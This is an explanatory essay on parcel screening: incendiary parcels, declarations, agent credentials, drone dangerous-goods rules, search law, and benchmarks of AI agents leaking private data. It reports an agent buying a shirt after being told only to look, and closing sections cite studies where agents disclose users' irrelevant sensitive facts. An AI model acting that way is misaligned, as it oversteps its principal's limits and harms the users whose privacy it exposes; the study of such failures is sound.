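In July 2024, four parcels containing incendiary devices left Vilnius, Lithuania, through the couriers DHL and DPD. One caught fire at DHL's hub at Leipzig airport, another in Poland and another at a DHL warehouse in Birmingham. The fourth failed to ignite. The head of Germany's domestic intelligence service said it was luck that the Leipzig parcel burned on the ground and not in the air. Lithuanian prosecutors blamed a group with ties to Russian military intelligence and had named 15 suspects by September 2025. Russia denied involvement.

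It isn't clear exactly what screening each parcel went through, but paper checks would probably have done little to stop them. A trusted-shipper scheme would have treated a private sender as unknown and relied on scanners to find the device. ICS2 collects data on goods entering the European Union, but these parcels were traveling within it or leaving it. The devices were hidden in what looked like ordinary consumer goods, so a description of those goods would not have raised suspicion. The parcels might even have passed a Chinese-style inspection, since the goods would have matched the waybill.

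An identity check would have produced a name, but a group like this can recruit someone else to stand at the counter. The name would still give the police a lead, though too late to protect the warehouse.

In August 2024 the TSA added security measures for some cargo bound for the United States, reportedly including a check on whether the carrier had an established business relationship with the sender. This makes a one-off attack harder, but it also hinders anyone sending a parcel abroad for the first time, and a patient attacker could get past it by building up a history of harmless shipments.

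### What a declaration is worth

Suppose that one sealed box in 10,000 contains drugs, and that an agent asks every sender what is inside. The drug sender says "books". So do many honest people, while perhaps 5 percent of honest senders mention something that needs attention, such as a battery or a bottle of medicine. Among the 9,500 or so boxes with an unremarkable description, one still contains drugs. Hearing "books" has made the agent very slightly *more* suspicious than it was before, if it does the sums correctly. (The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever smugglers give innocent answers at least as often as everyone else.)

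The same question works far better for dangerous goods. If 200 of those boxes contain a loose battery and three-quarters of their senders mention it when asked, the agent finds 150 of the batteries.

A declaration can protect the company that collects it without giving the company any useful information. Many people will have ticked a box confirming that a parcel contains nothing prohibited without reading the list. If the app won't continue until the sender ticks it, every completed order carries the same answer, but the company still has a signature to produce if something burns. One test of a useful declaration is whether any possible answer would change how the company handles the parcel. "Does it contain a battery?" passes if a yes leads to different packaging or a different service. The advance data on foreign mail was also meant to affect handling, but no description could have led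 to a hold at the two facilities that never placed one.

An agent has an advantage over a postal clerk because it may be able to check the declaration against other evidence. If the woman says the box holds a kettle she bought last month, and has let the agent see her orders, the agent can look up the kettle and its listed weight. If a hired worker then reports that the box weighs 11 kilograms, that is a reason to ask again, much as the Kuala Lumpur rider's single flatbread was. An order record that comes straight from the shop is better evidence than a photo of a receipt, which anyone can edit. Either can show that somebody bought a kettle, but not that it is in the box.

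A missing receipt is much weaker evidence against a sender than one that contradicts the sender's description. Honest people often have no receipt because they are sending gifts, hand-me-downs or homemade jam. If 40 percent of the honest senders in the example have no matching order, an agent that required a matching order would refuse about 4,000 honest boxes to stop at most one box of drugs. It seems better to check receipts only when they are available, and to react when they conflict with what the sender says is in the box.

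### Tying an agent to a person

When an AI agent books a courier, the courier has to work out who is responsible for the agent as well as who is sending the parcel. Much of the practical work on this concerns payments. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the AI company has the instruction not to buy, but nothing connects the three records.

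Existing credentials tend to be broad, which is part of the problem. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on someone's account without knowing the password. The user may have approved the access weeks ago, so a shop that receives a working access token (the data that unlocks the account) can't tell that today the user asked the agent only to look.

Luitel proposes a signed record that links the user's account, the specific agent and the limits of one task. The user approves the limits in advance, and the shop checks them before it sells anything. Every request includes a random reference number so that each company can link its own record to the same task. Each company keeps its records in a form that shows tampering. Since even a random number can link a person's activity across companies, Luitel wants it to expire quickly and be shared only among the companies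 involved.

Some tools for recording and verifying an agent's authority already exist, but the rest are mostly proposals. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the limits a user approved and what each participant saw, though it doesn't settle who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, published a draft concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. Its initial work would cover agents inside organizations but not those from untrusted outside sources, such as an errand agent contacting a courier firm. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill from July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would have NIST identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated the authority. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly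 require evidence that links the different companies' systems.

None of these proposals, as Luitel describes them, is about cargo, but the signed record would carry over fairly easily. For the sealed box it could state that a verified account holder asked this agent to move one box between two addresses today for $30, and that she described the contents as a kettle. The courier firm would learn that the description came from her and not from the agent's guesswork. It wouldn't learn whether the description was true. The bond in the 2026 customs rule suggests a useful addition, which is for the deployer to put up money that a courier or an injured outsider could claim if the record turned out to be false. A deployer with money at stake would have more reason to check who its customers are. (Both ideas are inferences from the payment and customs rules, and no courier is known to require either.)

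### Borrowed names and missing papers

A credential shows which account approved an errand, but it works just as well for a thief who has taken over that account. Stolen card details cause the same problem, as in the earlier example of the man who used them to buy a laptop. More checks at sign-up help somewhat, but they also make a verified account more valuable to steal or rent.

If an agent pays a worker to take a box to a courier's counter and the clerk asks for identification, the worker shows their own. The record then names someone who may know nothing about the contents and omits the principal. In that case, real-name posting would lead the police to the person least responsible, a risk Krook saw for hired workers generally. An agent that arranges such a job should make sure the parcel carries the principal's name, or at least a reference that the deployer can trace to her, as well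 as the worker's name.

Strict identity checks also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. Under the Chinese rules, a refugee without a passport or someone whose identity card was stolen may be unable to send a parcel. A woman leaving a violent partner may have identity papers but good reason to keep her new address out of a delivery company's database. These people are a small share of all customers, but they may well outnumber the smugglers, and it is easier for a determined smuggler to use someone else's name than for a refugee to get a passport.

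The American known shipper rule handles unknown senders better than the Chinese one, because under it they get different treatment instead of a refusal. An errand agent could likewise accept an inexpensive item but not a high-value one from a customer it can't verify, or book a service where the customer hands the box over at a staffed counter and a clerk can look inside with her permission. She would lose some convenience and perhaps an hour, but she could still send an ordinary item such as a kettle.

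## Drones and delivery robots with no human handling the cargo

A clerk at a parcel counter can notice that a box is damp or smells of gasoline. A drone or sidewalk robot may carry the same box from a shop's parking lot to a customer's door without passing anyone who could notice. American rules for flying dangerous goods were written for airlines whose staff load and unload packages, and the rules still rely on people to look at them.

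### Three inspections and a back garden

Suppose a pharmacy sends a customer a bottle of hand sanitizer by drone. Sanitizer is mostly alcohol, so it counts as dangerous goods because it is a flammable liquid. Three federal regulations govern when the aircraft operator has to inspect it.

Under 49 CFR 175.30, the operator may accept the bottle only after making sure that the rules allow it on an aircraft in that quantity and that it has the right papers, marks and labels. The operator must also inspect the package immediately before loading it, and must leave it behind if it has holes or is leaking. FindLaw's *Inspecting shipments* lists only one exemption from this inspection, for dry ice.

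Section 175.88 covers loading. Its inspection requirement applies to unit load devices, the large containers that airlines fill with many packages (eCFR, *Inspection, orientation and securing packages of hazardous materials*). That requirement hardly matters for one bottle, but the operator must also secure packages and keep them the right way up. Section 175.90 requires an inspection for damage or leakage after unloading (eCFR, *Damaged shipments*).

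At an airport, the same ground crew can do all of this. But a delivery drone may lower the bottle into the customer's garden on a cord and fly away, so nobody from the company is there to inspect it. PHMSA acknowledged in December 2025 that inspection by trained staff may be impractical at a private home. The customer is a poor substitute for them because she may be at work, and if she is at home, she may discover a leak by touching the liquid.

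The drone could photograph the package on the grass, but only from above, and a leak is often underneath. The company could also check the drone for traces of liquid when it returns. That would protect the next parcel but would come too late for this customer. (Both ideas are inferences, and neither would clearly satisfy the regulation.)

These inspections also happen only when the operator knows that a package contains dangerous goods, and they don't involve opening it. Staff have to examine the pharmacy's package before and after the flight if the pharmacy declares the sanitizer, but if a private sender puts the same bottle in a plain box without declaring it, nobody knows that the inspections apply.

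### Operators that will carry and operators that won't

A drone company's duties regarding dangerous goods depend on which aviation rules it flies under. Part 107, which covers drones under 55 pounds, prohibits them from carrying any dangerous goods. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't waive the ban, according to *Guidance for Transporting Hazardous Materials by Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, which PHMSA and the FAA issued together in November 2025.

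Companies that deliver parcels by drone beyond the pilot's sight currently need certification under Part 135, the rules for charter and commuter airlines. One of the two statuses they can choose, "will-carry", requires a special FAA authorization, called A055, that lists the dangerous goods the company may fly. To get it, the company needs an FAA-accepted manual and an FAA-approved training program.

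A "will-not-carry" operator has no such authorization, but according to a footnote in PHMSA's notice, it still needs a manual, a training program and trained personnel so that it can reject dangerous goods, including undeclared ones.

The will-not-carry operator arguably has a harder time recognizing dangerous goods, because it has to notice a bottle of sanitizer that nobody mentioned, while its competitor gets a shipping paper for it. On a conventional airline, the staff who accept freight are the most likely to notice. If a shop worker or a machine loads the drone instead, the operator's trained people may never be near the package. The operator would then have to train the shop worker or catch the bottle earlier by checking the order. Doing neither would be risky, since the law can treat a carrier as knowing what a reasonable person would have noticed.

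The rejection duty covers a surprising number of ordinary things. The joint guidance lists these among its examples:

- phones, laptops and defibrillators, because of their lithium batteries
- aerosols, paint and gasoline
- drain opener and tile cleaner
- some medicines, and first aid kits that contain alcohol-based products
- blood samples that may contain an infectious pathogen
- ammunition and flares
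- dry ice

The agencies warn that vibration, static electricity and conditions in the air can make seemingly harmless products leak, give off toxic fumes, catch fire or explode. They suggest checking the manufacturer's Safety Data Sheet, where Section 14 may give the product's transport classification. Software could do this for thousands of products in a shop's catalog, but not for cargo described only as "a box from my apartment".

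### Five steps for a can of paint

The guidance also has a five-step method for managing risk. It isn't legally binding in itself, but it draws on the safety management that Part 135 operators must already practice. Suppose a drone company that delivers for a hardware store wants to add spray paint. (The example is invented.)

1. **Analyze the system.** The company describes the whole operation, including who packs the paint, how the drone releases it, who lives under the route, and whether anything on board can detect heat or smoke.
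2. **Identify the hazards.** A can might burst on landing, or a clerk might pack it with something that reacts with it.
3. **Analyze the risk.** The company estimates how likely each hazard is and how severe its effects would be.
4. **Assess the risk.** It turns the estimates into scores and compares them on a grid. On a five-point scale, a burst can might score 2 for likelihood and 3 for severity, and a fire over a schoolyard 1 and 5.
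5. **Control the risk.** It might choose stronger packaging, a tether instead of a drop, a different route, or no paint at all. It then monitors whether the measures work.

This approach is sensible for paint, because the company can find out how paint behaves. With sealed boxes from strangers, the company can list many hazards at step two but has little basis for estimating how likely each one is at step three. It could perhaps use the rate at which other carriers find undeclared goods, though that rate leaves out the goods they miss.

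An operator that can't follow a particular rule may ask PHMSA for a special permit. The operator must show that its method is at least as safe as the rule requires or, if no required level of safety exists, that the permit is consistent with the public interest. By November 2025, PHMSA had received two applications for highly automated transport, both to deliver consumer products by drone.

### Shipping papers without a driver

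In its advance notice of proposed rulemaking, PHMSA asks how the dangerous-goods rules should change for drones, delivery robots, driverless trucks, and trains and ships without crews. This type of notice is a request for comments before the agency drafts any new rules. PHMSA described a formal proposal as only a potential next step, so the existing inspection rules still apply unless an operator gets a permit.

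A shipping paper identifies the dangerous goods on board and their quantity. Firefighters learn to look for it after a crash, and a truck driver must keep it where they can find it. A vehicle without a driver has nobody to hand it over. The railroads' association suggested sharing the information electronically and letting automated vehicles alert emergency services themselves. PHMSA also wondered whether a drone needs every detail on the paper, since responders can see that the drone carries only one package.

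Electronic papers could well be an improvement because they would survive a fire that destroyed the truck, but they would still be only as accurate as the shipper's description. PHMSA mentions that new technology may draft, verify and even certify shipping papers automatically. If "verify" means comparing the description with a product database, software could do it well. But if an errand agent guesses that the cargo is books and another program certifies the form because every field is complete, firefighters will get the wrong information from a certified form.

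Staff who handle dangerous goods need training in the rules, in safety and in security. PHMSA suggests that if software replaces them, it may need some equivalent, such as a certification system, and asks what that should be. A program that handles every declared package correctly would replace only part of what trained staff do. Under the 1998 interpretation, staff who accept air cargo must also watch for undeclared goods, so a certificate for their replacement ought to cover that too. (This is an inference.)

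The notice covers the problem of inspecting packages loaded at private homes and includes a question about the cost of remote inspection. According to the notice, some drones carry packages outside the aircraft, exposed to the weather, and some drop them from above the ground. Packaging that works in an airliner's hold may not withstand the weather or the drop. In 2025 PHMSA sought a contractor to study this, with a report due up to 21 months after the award. Bidding closed in July 2025, so the deadline is April 2027 at the earliest.

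Removing people also has some safety benefits. Airlines limit dry ice partly because it can suffocate the crew, which isn't a risk on a drone with no one aboard. A fire on the drone can't hurt a crew either, but no one is there to put it out.

Commenters disagreed about this in 2018, when PHMSA asked about automated road and rail vehicles. The tank truck carriers' association wanted the same performance standards for human and automated drivers. The firefighters' union worried about a loss of safety and thought automated vehicles should never carry materials that require placards, the diamond-shaped warning signs on trucks. When the federal truck safety agency asked in 2019 whether to restrict dangerous goods in fully automated trucks, most respondents favored restrictions.

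The dispute over drones is similar. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that drones carry small amounts over short distances, so papers, labels and pilot notifications designed for airliners make little sense for them. In its submission on the FAA's newer drone proposal, the Chamber asks the government to exempt certified operators from the dangerous-goods rules once the FAA has accepted their risk assessments (Crenshaw, 2025, *Comments BVLOS DOT Letter*).

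In *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025), the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, which represents transport unions, objects that manufacturers could certify for themselves that a container won't leak in a crash. It asks for crash tests, a ban on explosives and highly toxic substances except in emergencies, and incident reports to local fire departments.

The Chamber's point about quantity is reasonable for a bottle of sanitizer, but the proposed exemption would rest on an assessment of the goods the operator knows about. When a service accepts sealed boxes, the goods it doesn't know about may pose most of the risk.

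### Background checks for people who pack groceries

In August 2025, the FAA and the TSA proposed Part 108, rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Smaller operations would need only a permit, which would allow fleets of up to 100 drones weighing up to 55 pounds each, according to Supply Chain Dive. Larger operations would need a certificate. As PHMSA describes the proposal, certified delivery companies could get authority to carry dangerous goods on much the same terms as today's will-carry operators, with a manual, a training program and a risk assessment.

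The TSA's part surprised the industry. The agency would run background checks on supervisors, flight coordinators, and anyone with unescorted access to the drone, its controls, its flight path or the cargo loaded on it, according to Commercial UAV News. The check is the TSA's most thorough. It includes fingerprinting and covers terrorism watchlists, immigration status and criminal records. The TSA put the fee at $244 per person and the time at about an hour and a half, according to Crowell & Moring's *Securing the Skies* (2025).

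Delivery companies would also need a TSA-approved security program. It might include a security coordinator, measures to keep people away from the drones, and procedures for screening cargo.

Retailers objected mainly to the checks on people who pack orders. Axios' *Forgot the baby wipes?* reported that Walmart told the agencies the rule could cover hundreds of thousands of store workers. The fees alone would be nearly $49 million for 200,000 of them. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, said that results could take up to 60 days, which is too long for shops with high turnover and seasonal staff. DoorDash pointed out that people who deliver by car or bicycle face no such checks.

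Wing's chief executive, Adam Woodworth, went further and said that even shoppers would need checks, because they could touch macaroni and cheese that might later go on a drone. This seems exaggerated, because the proposal refers to cargo loaded for transport, and a box on a supermarket shelf doesn't obviously count as that yet. The objection about the staff who pack orders is much stronger.

The TSA wants the checks because someone with bad intentions could use a drone to attack people or carry prohibited cargo over homes. It already vets comparable workers in aviation, shipping and surface transport. The proposal also cites an executive order on criminals and terrorists using drones, including cartels that fly fentanyl across the border. Crowell & Moring add figures from 2022 congressional testimony, such as 235 reports of suspicious drone flights at or near chemical plants in Louisiana.

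Those examples show that drones can be dangerous, but they are weak evidence for vetting grocery clerks, because a cartel that flies its own drone doesn't need anyone working at Walmart. Stronger evidence would be cases of employees slipping something into delivery drones, but the published arguments don't seem to include any. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because drone delivery was still small when the TSA wrote the proposal.

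Crenshaw suggests excusing people who don't work for the drone operator, don't know where a package is going or can't change the route. A clerk who doesn't know the address can't easily aim a package at a particular victim. But the incendiary parcels from Vilnius burned in courier depots, and a device like that is dangerous wherever it goes off. The suggestion therefore protects better against targeted attacks than indiscriminate ones.

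Checks on staff also don't reveal what a sender has sealed in a box. At a supermarket that packs its own stock, a clerk is one of the few people who could add something harmful. For a service that accepts boxes from the public, the main unknown is the sender, so cargo screening would matter more. The TSA has said it would consider limiting which delivery systems it regulates by payload, range or intended use. It could reasonably add whether the operator accepts sealed parcels from the public.

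The rule isn't final. The White House office that reviews regulations has had it since July 10, 2026, and the FAA missed Congress's December 7 deadline. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the review was still under way on December 8. Until the review ends, operators can't know how many packers will need background checks.

The screening details will take longer, and the public may never see most of them. TSA's *Notice Soliciting Representatives for Technical Roundtables on Security of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) invites operators to describe their current security methods in closed meetings after the final rule comes out. Participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. The secrecy is understandable, since a public list of checks would help people evade them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the checks suit sealed boxes.

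### European drones and American pavements

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2019/947 sorts drone flights by risk. Flights in the "open" category need no prior authorization, but the drone may not carry dangerous goods or drop anything. Most parcel deliveries fall into the "specific" category, where the operator normally assesses the risks and gets authorization from a national authority. If the drone carries dangerous goods that could put bystanders at high risk in an accident, the flight belongs in the "certified" category, which has requirements closer to those for crewed aircraft.

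The European scheme is based more on the consequences of a crash than the flat American ban for small drones or the long list of duties for will-carry operators. A sturdy container of blood samples and a leaky can of solvent can fall into different categories, but an operator must know what it is carrying to tell which category applies. An operator carrying the sealed box from the apartment might have authorization for a flight with harmless cargo and unknowingly make one that needed certification.

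The air rules don't apply to pavement robots. PHMSA's notice barely discusses them, but it says operators may need clearer rules on when a robot's cargo needs marks and labels. Several American states have their own laws on "personal delivery devices", and these differ on dangerous goods.

Florida prohibits delivery robots from carrying any hazardous materials. Its definition of hazardous materials follows the federal one, so, read literally, the law would stop a robot from delivering a phone because of the battery. Texas prohibits only quantities that require placards under federal rules. Those rules require placards for any amount of the most dangerous materials, such as some explosives, but for most others only at 1,001 pounds or more. A pavement robot couldn't carry that much, so it could deliver a can of gasoline without violating the Texas restriction, though federal rules could still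 apply.

The Texas restriction is easier to obey because hardly anyone would send the materials it still covers by pavement robot. Florida's is safer in theory, but operators can follow it only if they know what is in every bag, and neither restriction includes a way to find out. Florida also requires someone to control or monitor the robot's navigation, but a person watching for curbs and pedestrians doesn't learn what the robot is carrying.

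### Whose goods go in the machine

The most important design choice for cargo is who may load the machine. In closed loading, the operator or a retailer it works with loads goods from its own stock, while open loading lets anyone send a sealed parcel. Both can use the same aircraft, software and route.

A closed system can settle most questions about dangerous goods before anyone places an order. The retailer classifies each product once and blocks drone delivery for those a drone may not carry. If a customer orders drain opener, the software can send it by van. Software is probably better at this than a busy clerk because it can check every order against the full list. The remaining errors are ordinary ones, such as a clerk picking up the wrong bottle or a supplier describing a product incorrectly.

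The joint guidance treats changes in loading as changes in risk, so it advises operators to repeat the five steps when they add vendors or begin accepting dangerous goods at a shipper's site instead of their own base. Neither change makes a system fully open, since a pharmacy still knows what it put in the bag. But the operator then relies on the pharmacy's catalog and the care of its staff, and a deployer that adds a thousand small shops to its app relies on the catalog of each one.

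A drone service that carries only a shop's own stock can still pick up unsafe cargo through returns. Suppose a drone delivers a phone, and the customer later sends it back because the battery has swollen. The order record still identifies the phone correctly but doesn't show the damage, and federal rules forbid damaged lithium batteries on aircraft if they are likely to overheat or catch fire. An agent that arranges the return should therefore ask why the customer is sending the phone back. If the customer mentions swelling or heat, the phone shouldn't go by drone.

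A pavement robot has a similar weakness when the customer unlocks the lid to take out her groceries, because anyone there can put something in. The operator can treat the compartment as closed again only if it confirms that the robot left empty. It could do this, for example, by weighing the robot or putting a camera inside, though a camera raises privacy problems.

The woman's sealed box has no catalog entry. To accept such boxes, a drone operator would need a substitute for the staff who know what goes into a retailer's bags. It could send a trained worker to her apartment to watch her pack, or have her bring the item unpacked to a counter. Either would put a person back into the delivery and might cost more than the $30 she offered. Without such a check, a will-not-carry operator would struggle to explain how it rejects undeclared dangerous goods, so for now it has good reason to decline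 her box and leave it to a courier who can at least handle it.

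## Opening, scanning and the privacy of lawful cargo

A courier could open the woman's sealed box, but opening every box would mostly mean looking at the belongings of people who had done nothing wrong, and some of them would have good reason to mind.

### Lawful things that can hurt their owner

Legal cargo can still cause harm if one particular person finds out about it, and the agent usually can't know who that person is. To take some invented examples, a box might hold HIV medication, and the worker who collects it might live two floors below the patient. Another might hold divorce papers that a woman's husband doesn't know about yet. Someone who has left a violent partner may be sending a lawyer photographs of her injuries and an old phone full of threats, and if the partner hears about it, he may try to get to the phone first. A convert may be ordering scripture to a house where the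 family would throw her out for owning it.

Governments also object to different goods at different times. In 1835 President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to keep "incendiary publications" aimed at slaves out of the southern mail, and an 1873 act banned contraceptives from the mail along with obscene books. Ex parte Jackson (1878), the Supreme Court's founding decision on sealed mail, discusses both episodes and is reprinted by Justia. A company that can examine every parcel can still do so after the list of banned goods changes.

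### What the government may open

The petitioner in that case had mailed a lottery circular, and a court had fined him $100. Justice Field, who had written the nitroglycerine opinion five years earlier, let the conviction stand. But he wrote that sealed letters and packages in the mail have the same protection as papers in their owner's home. Postal officials need a warrant to open them and may otherwise examine only "their outward form and weight". The government can use other evidence to enforce a ban, such as the recipient's testimony. The protection doesn't extend to newspapers and pamphlets that the sender leaves open, because anyone can see what they are.

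Field hardly needed to say any of this, because the record didn't show whether the lottery envelope was sealed. Later judges still treated what he said as settled. The lead opinion in *Walter v. United States* (Midpage) cites *Jackson* for the principle that an officer's authority to hold a package is distinct from his authority to examine it.

### FedEx's torn box

Early on May 1, 1981, a forklift tore a package at the Federal Express office at Minneapolis-St. Paul Airport. Following a company policy on insurance claims, two employees opened it. Under crumpled newspaper they found a ten-inch tube of silver duct tape. They cut it open and pulled out four plastic bags, one inside another, with about six and a half ounces of white powder in the innermost. They put everything back and called the DEA. An agent took the bags out again and tested a trace of the powder, which was cocaine.

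He had no warrant, but in United States v. Jacobsen (1984), which FindLaw reprints, the Supreme Court found that he hadn't violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The amendment restricts only the government, so it doesn't apply to a private person who isn't acting as the government's agent or with an official's participation or knowledge. Justice Stevens wrote that it made no difference whether the employees had opened the box by accident or on purpose, reasonably or unreasonably.

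This rule can protect ugly behavior. *The Admissibility of Evidence Located in Searches by Private Persons* describes the rule's origin in 1920, when detectives working for a man's employer broke into his office and blew the door off his safe. They gave his papers to a prosecutor, and the Supreme Court let the government keep them.

After a private search, the police may look again at what the private party saw, but they need separate justification to go further. In Walter, a private company opened a misdirected carton of films and read the labels. FBI agents then watched the films without a warrant, which was an unlawful search because nobody at the company had watched them. Justice White objected even to letting the police repeat a private search. He argued that, by the majority's logic, the police could search a locked house without a warrant if a burglar had already searched it and told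 them what he saw.

It is unclear how the rule applies when only software has examined the contents. In United States v. Wilson (2021), Google's software had matched a man's email attachments to known images of child abuse, and an officer opened them although no Google employee had. The Ninth Circuit held that the officer needed a warrant. Other appeals courts have accepted similar searches. The same dispute could plausibly arise over a parcel that a model has flagged from a scan but no person has examined.

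### When a courier works for the police

Courts usually ask whether officials knew about a private search and allowed it, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or had their own purposes. FedEx had its own purpose, which was to follow a company policy on insurance. If a detective asks a delivery company to open anything going to a certain address, the company is probably acting for the government.

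Regulation can also turn a private company's search into a government search, even if no police officer asks for it. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court considered drug tests that railroads gave their crews, some required by federal rules and others merely permitted. The Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the rules had removed legal obstacles to testing and made clear that the government preferred it. It then upheld the tests as reasonable. An American version of China's rule that couriers inspect parcels at the counter would therefore face a constitutional challenge, but a courier that inspected parcels on its own initiative would not.

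UPS's promise to New York to look for signs of cigarettes falls in between, because such signs can be on the outside of a package, where even postal officials may look. If UPS had promised to open boxes, its searches would have seemed much more like the state's own.

### Carriers that reserve the right to look

Since the Constitution doesn't stop a private carrier from opening packages, the limits come mostly from statutes and the contract, and the contract may set almost none. UPS gives itself "unrestricted liberty" to inspect air cargo and its packaging for any purpose, but no obligation to do so. In terms for customers in Macau, UPS also reserves the right to dispose of prohibited articles it finds or return them at the shipper's expense.

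Field's carrier in 1873 couldn't even insist on being told what was in a package. Modern carriers have gained a much larger power through terms that few customers read. An AI agent that books a courier can read them in full, and it may be accepting them on the principal's behalf. It would be reasonable for the agent to warn someone who is sending legal papers that the courier may open them, and to suggest sealed mail if she objects. (This is an inference. No source describes an agent that does it.)

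A German postal company, by contrast, can't simply use its terms to give itself unrestricted liberty to inspect parcels. Under section 206 of the criminal code, someone who works for a postal company and opens a sealed item entrusted to it without authority can face up to five years in prison. The offense also covers using technical means to learn the contents without breaking the seal, so an X-ray can be a crime too. Exceptions include securing the contents of a damaged parcel, which would probably have covered FedEx's torn box, and preventing danger to people.

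### Dogs that smell only drugs

In United States v. Place (1983), the Supreme Court reasoned that having a trained dog sniff a traveler's luggage for drugs isn't a search, because the sniff reveals only whether contraband is present. The Court applied the same reasoning to the cocaine test in Jacobsen, since a negative result wouldn't have shown the agent whether the powder was sugar or talc.

The Court extended this to ordinary traffic stops in Illinois v. Caballes (2005). A trooper stopped Roy Caballes for driving 71 miles per hour in a 65 zone. While the trooper wrote a warning ticket, another walked a dog around the car, and the dog alerted at the trunk, which contained marijuana. The Court held, by six votes to two, that the troopers did not need to suspect drugs before using the dog, because nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing them.

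Justice Souter, dissenting in Illinois v. Caballes, called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". One dog was wrong in 4 of 19 alerts while working for the postal service. A study that Illinois itself cited found false positive rates of 12.5 to 60 percent in artificial tests, depending on how long the dog had been searching. These errors matter because police open the trunk after an alert, exposing any lawful, private things inside. The sniff in Caballes therefore differs from the test in Jacobsen, where the powder was already on the desk.

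Scanners have a similar problem. An X-ray operator judges by shape and density, so a block of cheese can look much like contraband. An ordinary X-ray also fails the basic condition in Place, because the operator sees the outline of everything in the box.

### A scanner with one red light

Suppose a courier company scanned every parcel, had an AI model study the image, and showed its staff only a red or green light. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court Upholds Suspicionless Dog Sniffs* points out that a sniffer dog may well learn private facts but doesn't pass them on to its human partners. The model would be in much the same position, and under the reasoning in Caballes, a green light would reveal nothing the sender has a right to hide.

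The comparison with a dog holds only for true contraband. A power bank is legal to own, so a model that reported every "violation" would often be reporting lawful objects. Unlike a dog, a scanner also produces images that could remain on a server, where an employee, a hacker or a court could get at them later. And a software update could enable the model to recognize contraceptives or pamphlets overnight, without customers noticing.

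In his Jacobsen dissent, Justice Brennan imagined a device that could tell instantly whether a person was carrying cocaine, and pointed out that the Court's reasoning would let police stand on a street corner and scan everyone who passed. He thought courts should consider how a person had tried to keep something private, not just what the search revealed.

A sealed-box scanner could come close to satisfying the idea behind Place if it looked for a few things that are illegal for anyone to have, deleted each image at once, and had a low measured error rate. Staff would also need to ask the sender about a red light before cutting the tape. The case for such a scanner is strongest for explosives. Justice Ginsburg, who also dissented in Caballes, treated bomb-sniffing dogs as an entirely different matter because of the immediate danger.

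### Information that belongs in one place

Courts in these cases mostly ask whether a fact is private. In 2004 Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies technology, proposed a different test called contextual integrity, under which information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) lists the five things that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the principle that governs how and why it may be passed on.

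A woman tells her pharmacist that she takes insulin. It is normal for the pharmacist to tell her doctor, but most people would object if he told the courier, even though only the recipient has changed. The courier does need to know that the parcel must stay cold, which unavoidably hints at medicine, but doesn't need to know the name of the drug.

This fits errands better than a list of secrets, because the same fact can be harmless with one recipient and disastrous with another. It also lets an agent ask questions, as long as the answers go only to people who need them for the delivery. Its weakness is that it depends on settled expectations. People have long expected couriers not to look inside packages, but they may not yet have firm expectations about what an assistant that reads their email should tell a courier.

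### Do AI agents respect it?

Most agents in recent experiments do badly, although the experiments tend to make leaks likely. The experiments closest to carrying cargo involve shopping. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 180 tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites. In one example, a user wants affordable glucose test strips, and the accompanying emails and chats mention diabetes, a divorce and an income of $1,000 a month. The shop needs to know about the diabetes but not the divorce. Over 1,080 runs, agents revealed irrelevant facts about five times as often through clicks and scrolling as through the text they typed. Removing those facts beforehand improved task success by up to 17.9%. The models tested (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini) are now old.

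In *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), agents leaked irrelevant sensitive details in roughly 10 to 46 percent of 246 web tasks. GPT-4o scored 92% on privacy when it was only asked whether sharing the details would be appropriate, but 64% when it did the tasks as an agent. The paper reports a larger gap, apparently because it mistakenly uses task-completion scores instead of privacy scores. With the privacy scores, the two Llama models did better as agents than their answers suggested. A model's answers about privacy therefore don't reliably predict how it will act, which may be better or worse than they suggest.

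Newer models differ widely in how often they leak private information. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also has personal items on it. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, and the average across all the agents was 67.9%. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found rates from 32.5% to 94.4% for 12 agents on 936 tasks. Both are stress tests. *Capable but Careless* searched for scenarios that made other models leak, and *AgentCIScope* kept only tasks on which a trial agent had already leaked. The differences between agents are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

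How often agents leak information also depends on its kind. In tests by Guo and colleagues, agents leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time, but booking details 76.5% and personal preferences 84.7%. This pattern is bad for cargo privacy because the damaging fact is usually something like "she is sending a box to a divorce lawyer", which, unlike a card number, has no recognizable format.

Small failures add up over a series of tasks. Staab and colleagues built 986 sequences of four to eight tasks each. In one, the agent should give a plant sitter the door code and care instructions but none of the user's other secrets. The six models completed 68.1% to 89.5% of steps without a leak, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. A separate planning stage, in which the agent works out what each recipient could infer and asks the user when unsure, raised the share of leak-free sequences by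 22 to 55 percentage points. A plain instruction to respect privacy changed the share of leak-free steps by at most 3.2 points. In AgentDAM, which used simpler tasks, a privacy prompt with worked examples raised GPT-4o's score from 64% to 92%. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of office agents, found that neither larger models nor longer reasoning resolved the conflict between being useful and being discreet.

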